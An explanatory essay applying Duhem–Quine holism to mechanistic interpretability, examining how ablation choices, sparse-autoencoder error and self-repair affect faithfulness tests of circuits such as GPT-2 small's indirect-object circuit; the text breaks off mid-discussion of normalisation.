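# Auxiliary assumptions in tests of neural network circuits, and where the blame goes when a prediction fails

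## What a test of a circuit claim assumes

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a trained neural network do and how they work together to produce its outputs. Many of its results are circuit claims. A circuit claim is the hypothesis that certain parts of a network, connected in a certain way, carry out a certain behaviour. Researchers test the claim by switching some parts off, or overwriting them with values from elsewhere, and checking whether the output changes as it should if the claim is true.

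The circuit claim yields that prediction only if other premises also hold. The interference has to do what the researcher intends, and the network has to use the circuit on the test sentences. Much recent work also uses a second network to translate the first one's internal numbers into readable units, and that translation has to be good. Philosophers of science call premises like these auxiliary assumptions. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie with the hypothesis or with any of the auxiliaries, and the failure does not show which. This thesis is called Duhem–Quine holism, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Astronomers had already faced this difficulty in the 1840s.

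### Parts, ablations and dictionaries

Most circuit research concerns transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which it updates layer by layer. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which early circuit research relied on heavily, the list is 768 numbers long and passes through 12 layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each token separately. Every head and MLP block takes the stream as input and adds its output back into it. A head in layer 3 can therefore affect one in layer 9 without a direct connection, because its output becomes part of the later head's input. The model uses the stream's final state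 to compute a score for every token that could come next.

An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that the network computes on a particular prompt. Activations vary from prompt to prompt, unlike the weights, which are numbers fixed by training.

Ablating an activation means replacing it with another value to remove the information it carries. The replacement may be zero, the activation's average over many prompts, or its value in a run on another prompt. Copying the value from another run is called activation patching. Zero may be a value that the later layers never received in training, and they may respond oddly to it. A value from another prompt is one the network does produce, but copying it removes only the information that differs between the two prompts.

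One common test keeps the proposed circuit, ablates everything else, and measures how much of the behaviour survives. Researchers call the result the circuit's faithfulness and usually give it as a percentage. Let *m* be some measure of the behaviour, say the model's score for the right next word minus its score for a wrong one. Then:

faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit left − *m* with everything ablated) ÷ (*m* of the full model − *m* with everything ablated)

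At 100%, the circuit alone does as well as the whole model, and at 0% it does no better than a fully ablated model. The figure can exceed 100% if the ablation removes parts that were pushing the model away from the right answer. Some researchers skip the baseline and divide the circuit's score by the model's. Either way, the figure depends only on outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it behavioural faithfulness and distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the steps of an explanation to match the model's intermediate activations.

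What should the parts of a circuit be? Heads and neurons are the obvious candidates, but many of them respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, recount in their review of the field. A leading explanation is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which can work so long as each feature is active only rarely. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite an activation *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

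*x* = SAE(*x*) + error

Researchers give a direction a label, such as "inside a quotation", based on the texts that activate it, then use the labelled features as the parts of a circuit. The error is the part of the activations that the sum of these features leaves out, and it can be large. Sharkey and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million features for GPT-4. When its reconstruction replaced the real activations, the model predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. For GPT-2 small, they cite a 10% loss of performance with an SAE trained on task-specific text and a 40% loss with one trained on the full range of text.

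### One prediction, four auxiliaries

Suppose a researcher proposes a circuit, H, to explain how a small language model closes brackets. In H, one attention head carries the type of opening bracket forward to the current token, where a feature for "inside round brackets" or one for "inside square brackets" activates. A later head uses the active feature to raise the score of the matching closing bracket. She builds the circuit out of SAE features, writes 500 test prompts, and predicts a faithfulness of at least 80% (prediction O).

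The full model scores the right bracket 4.0 points above the wrong one, and a model with everything ablated scores it 0.5 points above. For O to hold, the circuit alone must produce a margin of at least 3.3. Its margin is 1.55, which is 30% of the way from 0.5 to 4.0.

To get from H to O she needed at least four further premises:

- A1: The dictionary captures what matters. It has features for the two kinds of bracket, and she has picked the right ones.
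- A2: Nothing relevant lies in the residual, meaning the reconstruction error. (It has nothing to do with the residual stream, despite the name.)
- A3: The prompts engage the mechanism.
- A4: The ablation removes only what she intends to remove.

If any of these assumptions is false, the test could produce the 30% even though H is true. The dictionary might spread "inside round brackets" over a dozen narrow features (brackets in code, brackets in citations and so on), of which she picked one. A1 would then be false even if the reconstruction were perfect. Or the dictionary might have the right two features, but the model keeps a second copy of the same information in a direction that the dictionary lacks. Her circuit would then lose that copy along with the reconstruction error, and A2 would be false. Half the prompts might come from texts so familiar that the model completes them from memory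 without using the circuit. The ablation might also distort the circuit's own signals, because transformers rescale the residual stream before each block, so removing many contributions at once changes the size of whatever remains.

She also assumes, among other things, that her code has no bugs and that a difference between two scores is a fair measure of bracket-closing. The line between hypothesis and auxiliary is not always sharp. The memorised prompts count against H if H is a claim about how the model closes brackets in general, but they are just bad test prompts if H covers only the cases in which the model works the answer out. She has to decide herself which of these H means, preferably before she sees the 30%.

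Written out, the reasoning is short:

Suppose a circuit claim H and four auxiliary assumptions, A1 to A4, together imply an observation O. If O does not occur, then at least one of H, A1, A2, A3 and A4 is false.

She can infer that at least one of the five statements is false, but nothing more. Five statements can be true or false in 32 combinations, and the failed prediction rules out only the one in which all five are true. H is still true in 15 of the remaining 31. This count shows how little she can infer from logic alone, but it doesn't measure how likely each combination is, which would require probabilities.

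Sharkey and colleagues come close to this point when they describe how researchers reverse-engineer a network. Researchers break it into parts, propose what the parts do, and test the proposal. If the test fails, Sharkey and colleagues write, either the breakdown into parts or the account of what the parts do needs improving. The bracket case adds two more possible sources of the failure, the prompts and the ablation.

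A passed test doesn't prove H either. If the figure had been 85%, H could still be false, because a fault in the ablation could have made up for what the circuit lacks.

### Duhem's claim and Quine's

Duhem made this argument about optics. *Physical Theory and Experiment* discusses Otto Wiener's attempt to refute F. E. Neumann's proposition about the direction in which polarised light vibrates. Wiener used this proposition to predict that light and dark bands would appear when two beams met in a certain way, but none appeared. His prediction also assumed that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness of the light. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's proposition is consistent with the result if the average potential energy measures brightness instead. Duhem observes that anyone who blames Neumann's proposition alone takes the other premises for granted, so their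 verdict is only as good as their confidence in those premises.

Duhem thought that what he called good sense may settle the choice when logic does not. Jean-Baptiste Biot spent years adding corrections to the theory that light consists of particles, which predicted that light travels faster in water than in air. When Léon Foucault found that it travels slower, Biot gave up the theory. He could logically have blamed some assumption about how water acts on the particles, but Duhem judged that he would have lacked good sense to hold out any longer. Duhem admits that good sense is vague and that both camps in a quarrel claim it. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, accepts the idea but treats it as the start of a problem rather than its solution. He adds that Duhem himself rejected atomism, Maxwell's electrodynamics and Einstein's relativity.

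Quine's claim is much stronger than Duhem's, which concerned the hypotheses of physics and limited groups of them. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) held that our statements about the world face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body", by which he meant the whole of science. He concluded that "any statement can be held true come what may" if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere, such as pleading hallucination or amending a law of logic. He did not recommend this. He thought people naturally prefer the revision that disturbs their other beliefs least, and that simplicity also counts, but he regarded these preferences as pragmatic.

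Duhem's version is the useful one for circuits. Gillies points out that astronomers relied on many premises to calculate the orbit of Uranus, but that bees collecting nectar was not among them. Similarly, nobody will defend the bracket circuit against a failed prediction by revising arithmetic. Only a few assumptions could plausibly be at fault, and a researcher can write most of them down. Quine later called his 1951 statement "needlessly strong" and spoke of clusters of sentences just large enough to imply something observable, although Verhaegh argues in *Quine’s ‘Needlessly Strong’ Holism* that he had changed his emphasis rather than his view.

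Duhem exempted physiology from even the weaker claim, because he thought the comparison between theory and fact was simple there. His example is a physiologist who cuts an anterior root of a spinal nerve and expects the animal to lose movement in some part of the body but keep feeling there. This is roughly an ablation experiment, and it is hard to see why it should be exempt, since the prediction also assumes that the knife cuts nothing else. Duhem partly conceded this when he wrote that a physiologist who uses a thermometer or a galvanometer also relies on a whole group of theories, though ones developed by others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, philosophers since have tended to think that the same problem arises in every field. Its example is a test of what a particular gene does.

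Interpretability has one advantage over nearly every other empirical science. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that its observations are exact, its experiments are perfectly repeatable, and researchers can intervene on any part of a network at any point. Auxiliary assumptions about faulty telescopes and unsteady observers therefore almost disappear. Duhem compared the physicist with a failing theory to a doctor, who must infer the source of an illness from symptoms of the whole body, and contrasted him with a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and inspect each wheel. A circuit researcher can inspect the parts of a network as the watchmaker does, but like the physicist, she cannot test the parts of her theory separately. Removing a head, for instance, does not tell her whether the removal did only what she intended.

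Verhaegh sets out two objections that further narrow holism's reach. One, from Elliott Sober, is that auxiliaries differ from the hypothesis under test because scientists choose ones they already have good reason to believe. A woman who takes a pregnancy test learns something about whether she is pregnant but nothing about how reliable such tests are, which would take a different experiment to find out. Verhaegh replies on Quine's behalf that holism concerns only what logic compels, so it is compatible with Sober's point about what is reasonable. This reply seems right. A researcher can reasonably rely on an ablation or a dictionary, as the woman relies on her test, if somebody has measured how often it gives misleading results. Otherwise, a failed prediction leaves open whether the circuit claim or an auxiliary is wrong.

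Adolf Grünbaum's objection is that even if logic permits us to keep H, there may be no new auxiliaries that, together with H, imply what actually happened. Quine granted this in a 1962 letter and said that his thesis, as he had used it, was "probably trivial". In the bracket case, it is much easier to blame the ablation than to explain how it made a correct circuit score 30% instead of 60%, and there may be no believable explanation.

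### Neptune, Vulcan and the test of a rescue

By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus, then the outermost known planet, was straying from the orbit they had calculated with Newton's theory of gravitation. The calculation also assumed that no planet beyond Uranus was disturbing its orbit. John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Leverrier in France both kept Newton's theory, dropped that assumption, and worked out where an eighth planet would have to be. In 1846 observers found Neptune a little under one degree from the predicted place (52 minutes of arc, on Gillies's figures).

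The point at which Mercury's orbit comes closest to the Sun also creeps forward slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. Leverrier again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit, with the mass and path needed to explain the discrepancy, but nobody could find it. In 1898 Simon Newcomb put the excess at 41.24 seconds of arc per century, give or take 2.09, which is just over a hundredth of a degree. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity gave an excess of 42.89 seconds without an extra planet, and this time the fault was in Newton's theory.

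A rescue keeps the hypothesis after a failed prediction and blames an auxiliary assumption. The Neptune and Vulcan rescues had the same form, and Le Verrier had a hand in both. Nothing on paper marked Vulcan as the one that would fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Duhem's appeal to good sense offers little help, since good sense would surely have favoured another planet both times. The cases differed because astronomers could see Neptune through a telescope, an observation that did not depend on the anomaly in Uranus's orbit. The Neptune rescue correctly located the error in that one calculation, but it did not prove Newton's theory, which is strictly speaking false.

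Karl Popper, the philosopher who made refutability the mark of a scientific theory, allowed changes to auxiliary assumptions only if they left the theory more open to test than before. A change made to save a theory is ad hoc if it yields no new prediction by which the change itself could be tested. Popper was also more hopeful than Duhem about finding the faulty part. In a passage that Verhaegh quotes, Popper says that the temporary successes of our theories let us attribute refutations to particular portions of them with reasonable success.

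The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes Lakatos's methodology as a radical revision of Popper's criterion. Lakatos judged whole series of changes instead of single ones. A series is progressive if the changes predict something new and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if they only absorb one failure after another. Lakatos imagined an astronomer who explains a straying planet by a second planet too faint to see, explains the failure to find the second planet by a cloud of dust, and explains the failure to find the dust by a magnetic field that upset the instruments. Each excuse can be tested, so Popper's condition alone would not rule them out, but the series is degenerating because every test fails to find what the astronomer proposed.

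By these standards the Vulcan hypothesis was not ad hoc, because it made a new prediction, though the prediction turned out to be wrong. The rescue of a circuit claim can be judged by whether it made a new prediction and whether anyone checked it.

If the bracket researcher blames her prompts because the model has memorized many of them, faithfulness should rise above 80% on sentences she has just made up and stay low on famous ones. She can run that comparison quickly. If she blames the error term because it holds a second copy of the bracket information, then changing only that part of the activation, from its value on a round-bracket prompt to its value on a square-bracket one, should push the model towards the wrong bracket. But if she can say only that the ablation must have broken something, the rescue is ad hoc as it stands. It may still be true, since ablations do break things, but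 to test it she would have to say what broke and what else should go wrong if she is right.

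## How the ablation scheme changes the verdict on the indirect-object circuit

The bracket circuit was hypothetical, but the indirect-object circuit is real, and researchers have studied it more than any other circuit in a language model. It completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the café, John handed a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, and reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the full model's performance. Two years later, other researchers repeated the test with small changes to the ablation and got some scores far above 100% and others below 0%.

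### The task and the heads

Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification. Each test sentence introduces two people, repeats one of them (the subject, here John), and stops where the other (the indirect object, here Mary) should come next. The task can be solved by collecting the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one left over. They measure performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

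A head attends to the earlier tokens it draws on most. In the proposed circuit, previous token heads copy information about each word onto the word after it, so "went" carries information about "John". At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John", while induction heads use the copied information to find and attend to "went". Both groups pass on a signal that the name has occurred before, and where. At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this signal to turn the name mover heads' attention away from "John". The name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

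The circuit also has negative name mover heads, which lower the score of whatever name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Backup name mover heads take over the copying if someone disables the regular ones.

Some of the evidence for these roles involves no ablation. To check that name mover heads copy names, Wang and colleagues took the activation at a name, multiplied it by the head's own weights, and looked at which tokens the result favoured. The name was among the top five more than 95% of the time for all three name mover heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This test covers only single heads, so to show that the 26 heads together are enough for the task, they had to ablate the other heads.

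"Interpretability in the Wild" replaces a head's output with an average rather than zero, because later parts of the network may rely on the head's average output as a constant and because zeros gave noisy results. The average is taken over sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names (the ABC sentences). It keeps whatever is the same in all these sentences, such as the grammar and the fact that a name comes next, and removes what varies, such as which name it is. Averaging over the task's own sentences would have removed too little, because one name recurs in each of them and the average would still include the information that a name recurs, which the circuit is supposed to detect.

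With the other heads ablated in this way, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, which is 87% of its original value. This percentage doesn't subtract a baseline for a fully ablated model. Wang and colleagues also left every MLP block running, so the figure is about which heads matter, not the whole network. When they knocked out all the MLP blocks after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

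### Six choices

An ablation scheme is the full set of choices that go into an ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six of these choices.

| Choice | Options | The 87% test |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads, neurons, features | Heads |
| Kind of component | Nodes, edges, branches | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, mean, value from another prompt | Mean over ABC sentences |
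| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit specifies | Specified positions |
| Direction | Destroy information on a normal prompt, or restore it on an altered one | Destroy |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside |

A node is one part of the network, such as an attention head. Ablating a node changes what every later part receives from it. An edge is the connection from one part to another, and ablating it changes only what that one recipient gets. A branch is a whole route from input to output. A real transformer has so many branches that testing them all is usually impractical.

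The direction of patching affects whether information can bypass the circuit. If a researcher runs the model on an ABC sentence and restores the circuit's activations from the original sentence, the restored information can reach the output through connections outside the circuit. If she runs the original sentence and ablates everything outside the circuit, the information about the names has to flow through the circuit. Researchers have reported both kinds of result as faithfulness. Miller and colleagues compared six methodological choices across seven earlier circuit papers, and no two papers matched on all six.

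### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of heads and the connections between them, but they ablated only heads to get the 87% figure. This left intact every connection between two heads in the circuit, including ones that the circuit doesn't contain, such as those from the previous token heads to the name movers. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections instead, the score rose to an average close to 150%, as they reported in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*.

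A score of 150% means that the ablation also removed connections that suppressed the right answer, so it is no better than a score of 100%. Miller and colleagues found this result especially worrying because ablating edges at specified positions is the test that best fits what Wang and colleagues had proposed. They blamed the circuit, concluding that the set of edges Wang and colleagues specified is much less faithful than the set of heads they tested.

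Other changes lowered the score. Miller and colleagues replaced the average over ABC sentences with the value from a single ABC sentence, which they call resample ablation (another name for activation patching). Scores were lower for both nodes and edges, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Scores also fell when they did not distinguish between token positions. The circuit did consistently better on sentences that begin "When John and Mary" and repeat John (the BABA order) than on those that begin "When Mary and John" and repeat John (ABBA).

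Even the number of ABC sentences in the average affected the score, which rose steadily as Miller and colleagues used more of them. According to their post, they had to average over only about four to reproduce the published 87%. They suspect that an average over so few sentences still resembles particular names and pushes the model towards particular wrong answers.

There are also two ways to turn logit differences into a percentage:

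ratio of averages = average of the circuit's logit differences ÷ average of the model's

average of ratios = average, over prompts, of (circuit's logit difference ÷ model's)

Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages. Here are both on three invented prompts:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 220% |

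The averages are 3.33 for the model and 2.9 for the circuit, so the ratio of averages is 87%. The average of the three ratios is 127%. The two results differ because the model barely favors the right name on the third prompt, and dividing by 0.5 inflates a small difference. If the model's figure on that prompt were 0.01, the prompt's ratio would be 11,000% and the average of ratios 3,720%. If the figure were −0.5, meaning the model slightly favored the wrong name, the ratio would be −220% and the average −20%, even though the circuit does better than the model on that prompt. The ratio of averages would be 91% in the first case and 97% in the second.

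On the real sentences, Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher figures from the average of ratios, which their post calls the more natural measure. The ratio of averages seems the safer choice here for summarizing the result in one number. It can also be unreliable if the model's positive and negative logit differences across prompts nearly cancel, but the average here is 3.56, which is far from zero.

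The ratio of averages doesn't show how much scores vary between prompts. Miller and colleagues found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, as division by a tiny number would produce. But scores for the middle half of the prompts also spanned up to 50 percentage points, and few prompts came close to 100%. A circuit that does what the model does should match it on most sentences, but this one matches it mainly on average. Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers also report the worst case.

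The problem also arises with another circuit, which Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak proposed for completing Python documentation in a small attention-only model. In their test, the circuit gave 58% correct answers, against 56% for the full model. They had also specified edges and token positions but ablated whole heads at all positions. Distinguishing between positions sharply lowered this circuit's score but had raised the score of the indirect-object circuit. Therefore, no standard correction could convert a score under one scheme into a score under another.

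A third circuit, in the model Pythia 2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Its accuracy fell to zero under resample ablation, which used replacement values from an athlete in a different sport and so pushed the model towards a wrong answer. A model with no information about the athlete should get a third of the answers right, and that is roughly what happened when Miller and colleagues replaced everything with averages. They don't count the resample result against the original work, which aimed to find where recall happens, not to list the whole circuit. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance with either kind of replacement value.

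### A network with a known program

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained network, so it is hard to say which of these scores is right. Miller and colleagues therefore used networks built with Tracr, which compiles a short program into a transformer's weights without training. Anyone can read the program and see what each part does.

The example, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the share of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5. The model has two layers, but only one MLP block and one attention head contribute to the output. The MLP block marks each "x" as 1 and every other character as 0, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The head then averages these marks from the start of the sequence up to the current position.

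To do this, the head needs the marks, which come from the MLP block. It also needs each character's position, so that it averages over the right characters, and this comes along a direct edge from the input. Does that edge belong to the circuit?

Suppose a researcher ablates the edge by copying its value from a run on z, w, w, y, x. The characters are different, but the head takes only positions from this edge, and those are the same. The output doesn't change, so under resample ablation the edge is not part of the circuit. If she instead sets the edge to zero, the head loses the positions and can no longer tell which characters to average, so under zero ablation the edge has to be in the circuit.

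This explained why three circuit-finding algorithms had all failed to fully recover the known circuits when Arthur Conmy and colleagues tested them on X-Proportion and another compiled model. The answer key listed the edges needed under zero ablation, but the algorithms searched by resample ablation or an approximation to it. Miller and colleagues changed the key to the edges needed under resample ablation, and all three algorithms recovered the circuits perfectly. They had also modified two of the algorithms to rank edges instead of nodes. The third, ACDC, already worked on edges, so of these two changes, only the new key applied to it.

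In Duhem's terms, the failed prediction was that a good algorithm would find the known circuit, and the false auxiliary assumption was that the known circuit was defined in the same way as the circuits the algorithms search for. Blaming this assumption was not ad hoc, because it led to the correct prediction that the algorithms would do much better when tested against a circuit that matched their definition.

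Something similar happens in trained models. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that the model needs more components left in the circuit to keep performing well under zero ablation than under mean ablation. The paper attributes this to zeros being unlike the inputs that later layers normally receive, but zeros might also remove constant information that the task needs, as in X-Proportion. Without a program to read, it is hard to tell how much each effect contributes.

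### Which choices belong to the claim

Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". They recommend zero ablation if a researcher wants the circuit to include whatever determines that a name should come next, and mean ablation if she takes that for granted and asks only how the model picks the name. A commenter on their post objected that an average over ordinary web text would work as well as zero, since it would not carry the information that a name should come next either. Miller and colleagues agreed that their wording had been imprecise. The sentences used to compute the average determine what information stays in the network.

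The ablation is an unusual auxiliary assumption because changing it also changes the hypothesis being tested. When Poincaré changed the assumption about what measures the brightness of light, Neumann's proposition about polarised light stayed the same. With ABC averages, the hypothesis is that these heads choose between the names once the model is set to produce one. Switching to zeros adds the claim that the same heads can also set the model up to produce a name. A high score with ABC averages and a low score with zeros would therefore not conflict. A researcher cannot hold the hypothesis fixed and ask whether the ablation is to blame for a failed prediction, because the hypothesis is not fully specified until she has chosen the ablation.

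The argument doesn't extend to all six choices, though. If a circuit consists of particular edges at particular positions, the test should ablate edges and distinguish positions, as Miller and colleagues say. Testing whole heads was therefore a mismatch, and the 87% is the result for a larger circuit that contains every connection among the 26 heads. The number of ABC sentences doesn't change what the claim means either, and only affects how noisy the average is.

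The choice between an ABC average and a single ABC sentence is harder to classify. Both are meant to remove the information that varies between these sentences. One commenter sees both as approximations, which take little compute, of the model's typical output over all the possible replacements, which a researcher could estimate directly by running many replacements and averaging the outputs. If so, the difference between the two scores is a side effect of the method, and whether it has spoiled the test is an ordinary auxiliary question of the A4 kind. Miller and colleagues consider the choice more substantive, because a value from one sentence biases the model towards a particular wrong output.

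Saying that the ablation defines the task lets a researcher whose circuit fails under one scheme look for another under which it passes, then claim that this was the task she meant. This objection doesn't apply to Wang and colleagues' choice of replacement value, because they chose the ABC sentences for a stated reason that follows from the task. A researcher who narrows the claim only after a failure should make a new prediction. In this case, if the heads determine which name the model outputs once it is already predicting a name, they should also score well when the replacement values are averages over other sentences that end just before a name.

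### Choosing the replacement value by optimisation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, try to separate the intended effect of an ablation from its side effects. An ablation can do damage through deletion, which removes the information a part carried, and through what they call spoofing, where the replacement value adds false information. If a head carries "Mary" and the replacement comes from a sentence about Alice, the network loses "Mary" and also gains "Alice", which may contradict what other heads carry.

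The proposed remedy is to replace the activation with the constant that does the least damage, found by gradient descent. Because a constant doesn't depend on the input, this removes all the information the activation carried about it. No other uninformative replacement does less damage on average, because any such replacement is either a constant or a random choice among constants, and the average damage over several constants can't be less than the damage from the best one. If mean or resample ablation does more damage than the best constant, the excess must therefore be spoofing, which is damage caused by the inserted value rather than by the loss of information.

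On the indirect-object task, for the median head or MLP block in GPT-2 small, replacing the output with the best constant did 33% as much damage as replacing it with the mean, 18% as much as using a resampled value and 11% as much as using zero. By this measure, about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation of the median component came from the replacement value.

The ablation scheme also changes the verdict on the hand-built circuit, which looks close to the best possible under optimal ablation but poor under the older schemes. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size that Li and Janson found had a 29% lower loss (a measure of how far a circuit's predictions stray from the full model's). Under the older ablations, circuits with fewer edges had losses 84% to 85% lower than the hand-built one. Li and Janson blame the older ablations, partly because the people who studied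 the model so thoroughly had probably found its important parts. That reasoning uses hypothesis H to judge the auxiliary assumption, so it cannot also count as support for H. The proof about constants is better evidence against the older ablations because it doesn't depend on any circuit.

Optimal ablation still does not settle which task the circuit performs, because the best constant depends on the sentences used to find it. If every sentence repeats a name, the constant can encode that repetition, information that Wang and colleagues took care to remove.

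### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not settled on a single ablation scheme. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) both use mean ablation. The second paper also subtracts the score of a fully ablated model before taking the ratio of averages. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) resamples the edges outside the circuit and compares each circuit with 100 random sets of edges of the same size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation, acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value, and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation.

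The benchmark *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) has gone furthest towards a common standard. Mueller and colleagues take the replacement values for each test prompt from a fixed partner prompt, because they accept that the partner largely defines the task. They note that if the partner replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name, rather than simply producing the indirect object.

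Mueller and colleagues also split faithfulness into two measures and compute both over a range of circuit sizes. The first rewards high performance, so 150% is better than 100%. The second measures distance from the full model, so 150% is as bad as 50%. The second measure would penalize the edge version of the indirect-object circuit for outperforming the full model.

Results on this benchmark still depend on whether the circuit search used the same kind of ablation as the evaluation. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, searched for routes through GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, once by deleting each route's contribution and once by replacing it with the contribution from a partner prompt. The benchmark's performance score was 0.72 for deletion and 2.24 for replacement. They had expected replacement to do better because the benchmark also uses partner prompts. On the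 larger Qwen-2.5, they found no significant difference, possibly because their search had covered too few routes.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* points out that patching between paired prompts has its own limitation, because it misses any part whose activation differs from one pair to the next but not within a pair, even if the task depends on that part. The position edge in X-Proportion is an extreme case because its value is the same on every prompt.

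A circuit can also score high because of how the ablated nodes were chosen. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that someone who ablates many nodes at once can choose them so that their effects cancel, and so get almost any result from a very small circuit. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found a related problem with zero ablation in a Llama model. On several languages, a comparison set of heads scored higher on faithfulness than the proposed circuit, although removing that set did much less harm than removing the circuit. The faithfulness test keeps a set of heads and ablates the rest, so a high score can mean only that the ablation removed heads that were interfering.

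Some recent work varies the replacement value within the experiment. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares two ways of finding backup heads in the indirect-object circuit under zero, mean, resample and random-noise replacement. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement value, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A method that accounts for which other heads are already missing scored between 0.94 and 0.97 under all four. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) likewise holds its sets of heads fixed and measures how their effects change between removal and two directions of patching, without assuming that one circuit will be right for every kind of ablation.

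## Backup heads and induction heads, where the circuit hypothesis was revised

Most of the argument over the indirect-object circuit's score was about the ablation. In two other cases, a prediction failed and researchers changed the circuit hypothesis instead. In the first, which involved the same circuit, Wang and colleagues removed the heads that output the answer, but GPT-2 small still gave the right name. In the second, the usual account of induction heads explained only 35% of what those heads contribute.

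### Removing the name movers

To check for heads they had missed, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name mover heads at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues could have blamed the ablation, but they used path patching to look for other heads doing the same job. Path patching measures a head's direct effect by changing its output and letting the change reach the model's final scores only by routes that pass through no other head. After the knockout, several heads whose direct effects had been slight became the main contributors. Wang and colleagues called eight of them backup name mover heads. They kept any head that was not already in another group and had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they admit was arbitrary.

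The eight heads were chosen for what they did after the knockout, so the fact that they compensate for it is not independent evidence. Their behaviour in the intact model is better evidence, and it is mixed. Four attend and copy much as the name movers do, two copy both names equally, and two favour the wrong name.

After the knockout, the negative name movers also lowered the right name's score less, and one even raised it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) explains why. These heads attend to a name because earlier heads have written it towards the output. When the researchers replaced what the negative heads receive from the name movers with an activation from an ABC sentence, the negative heads stopped preferring the right name. The gap between their attention to the two names shrank to 0.08 for one head and 0.0006 for the other.

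### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one part. If so, a model trained without dropout should not have backup heads.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one attention layer by replacing its output with its output on another prompt, and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. Often a later attention layer contributed more than before. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the top answer, lowered it less. At the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The attention layers' share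 of the response was larger after early ablations. After an ablation at layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLP blocks.

Self-repair is when later parts of a network make up for an ablated one. This experiment shows that it doesn't require dropout, though dropout might still add to it. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of one name mover head grew as the model was fine-tuned on the indirect-object task. The paper suggests dropout and a growing number of backup heads as the cause, but leaves this for future work.

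Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from narrow tasks to ordinary text. They define the effect as:

self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is the remaining 0.3. Measured across a million tokens, self-repair occurred for many heads in Pythia-1B, and it also occurred in the later layers of other model families. It follows no simple rule. For the same head, it can be near zero on one token and larger than the head's original effect on another, in which case the model does better without the head.

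Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, although no later head or MLP block could respond to their removal. The cause was normalisation. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and every remaining contribution grows:

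change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

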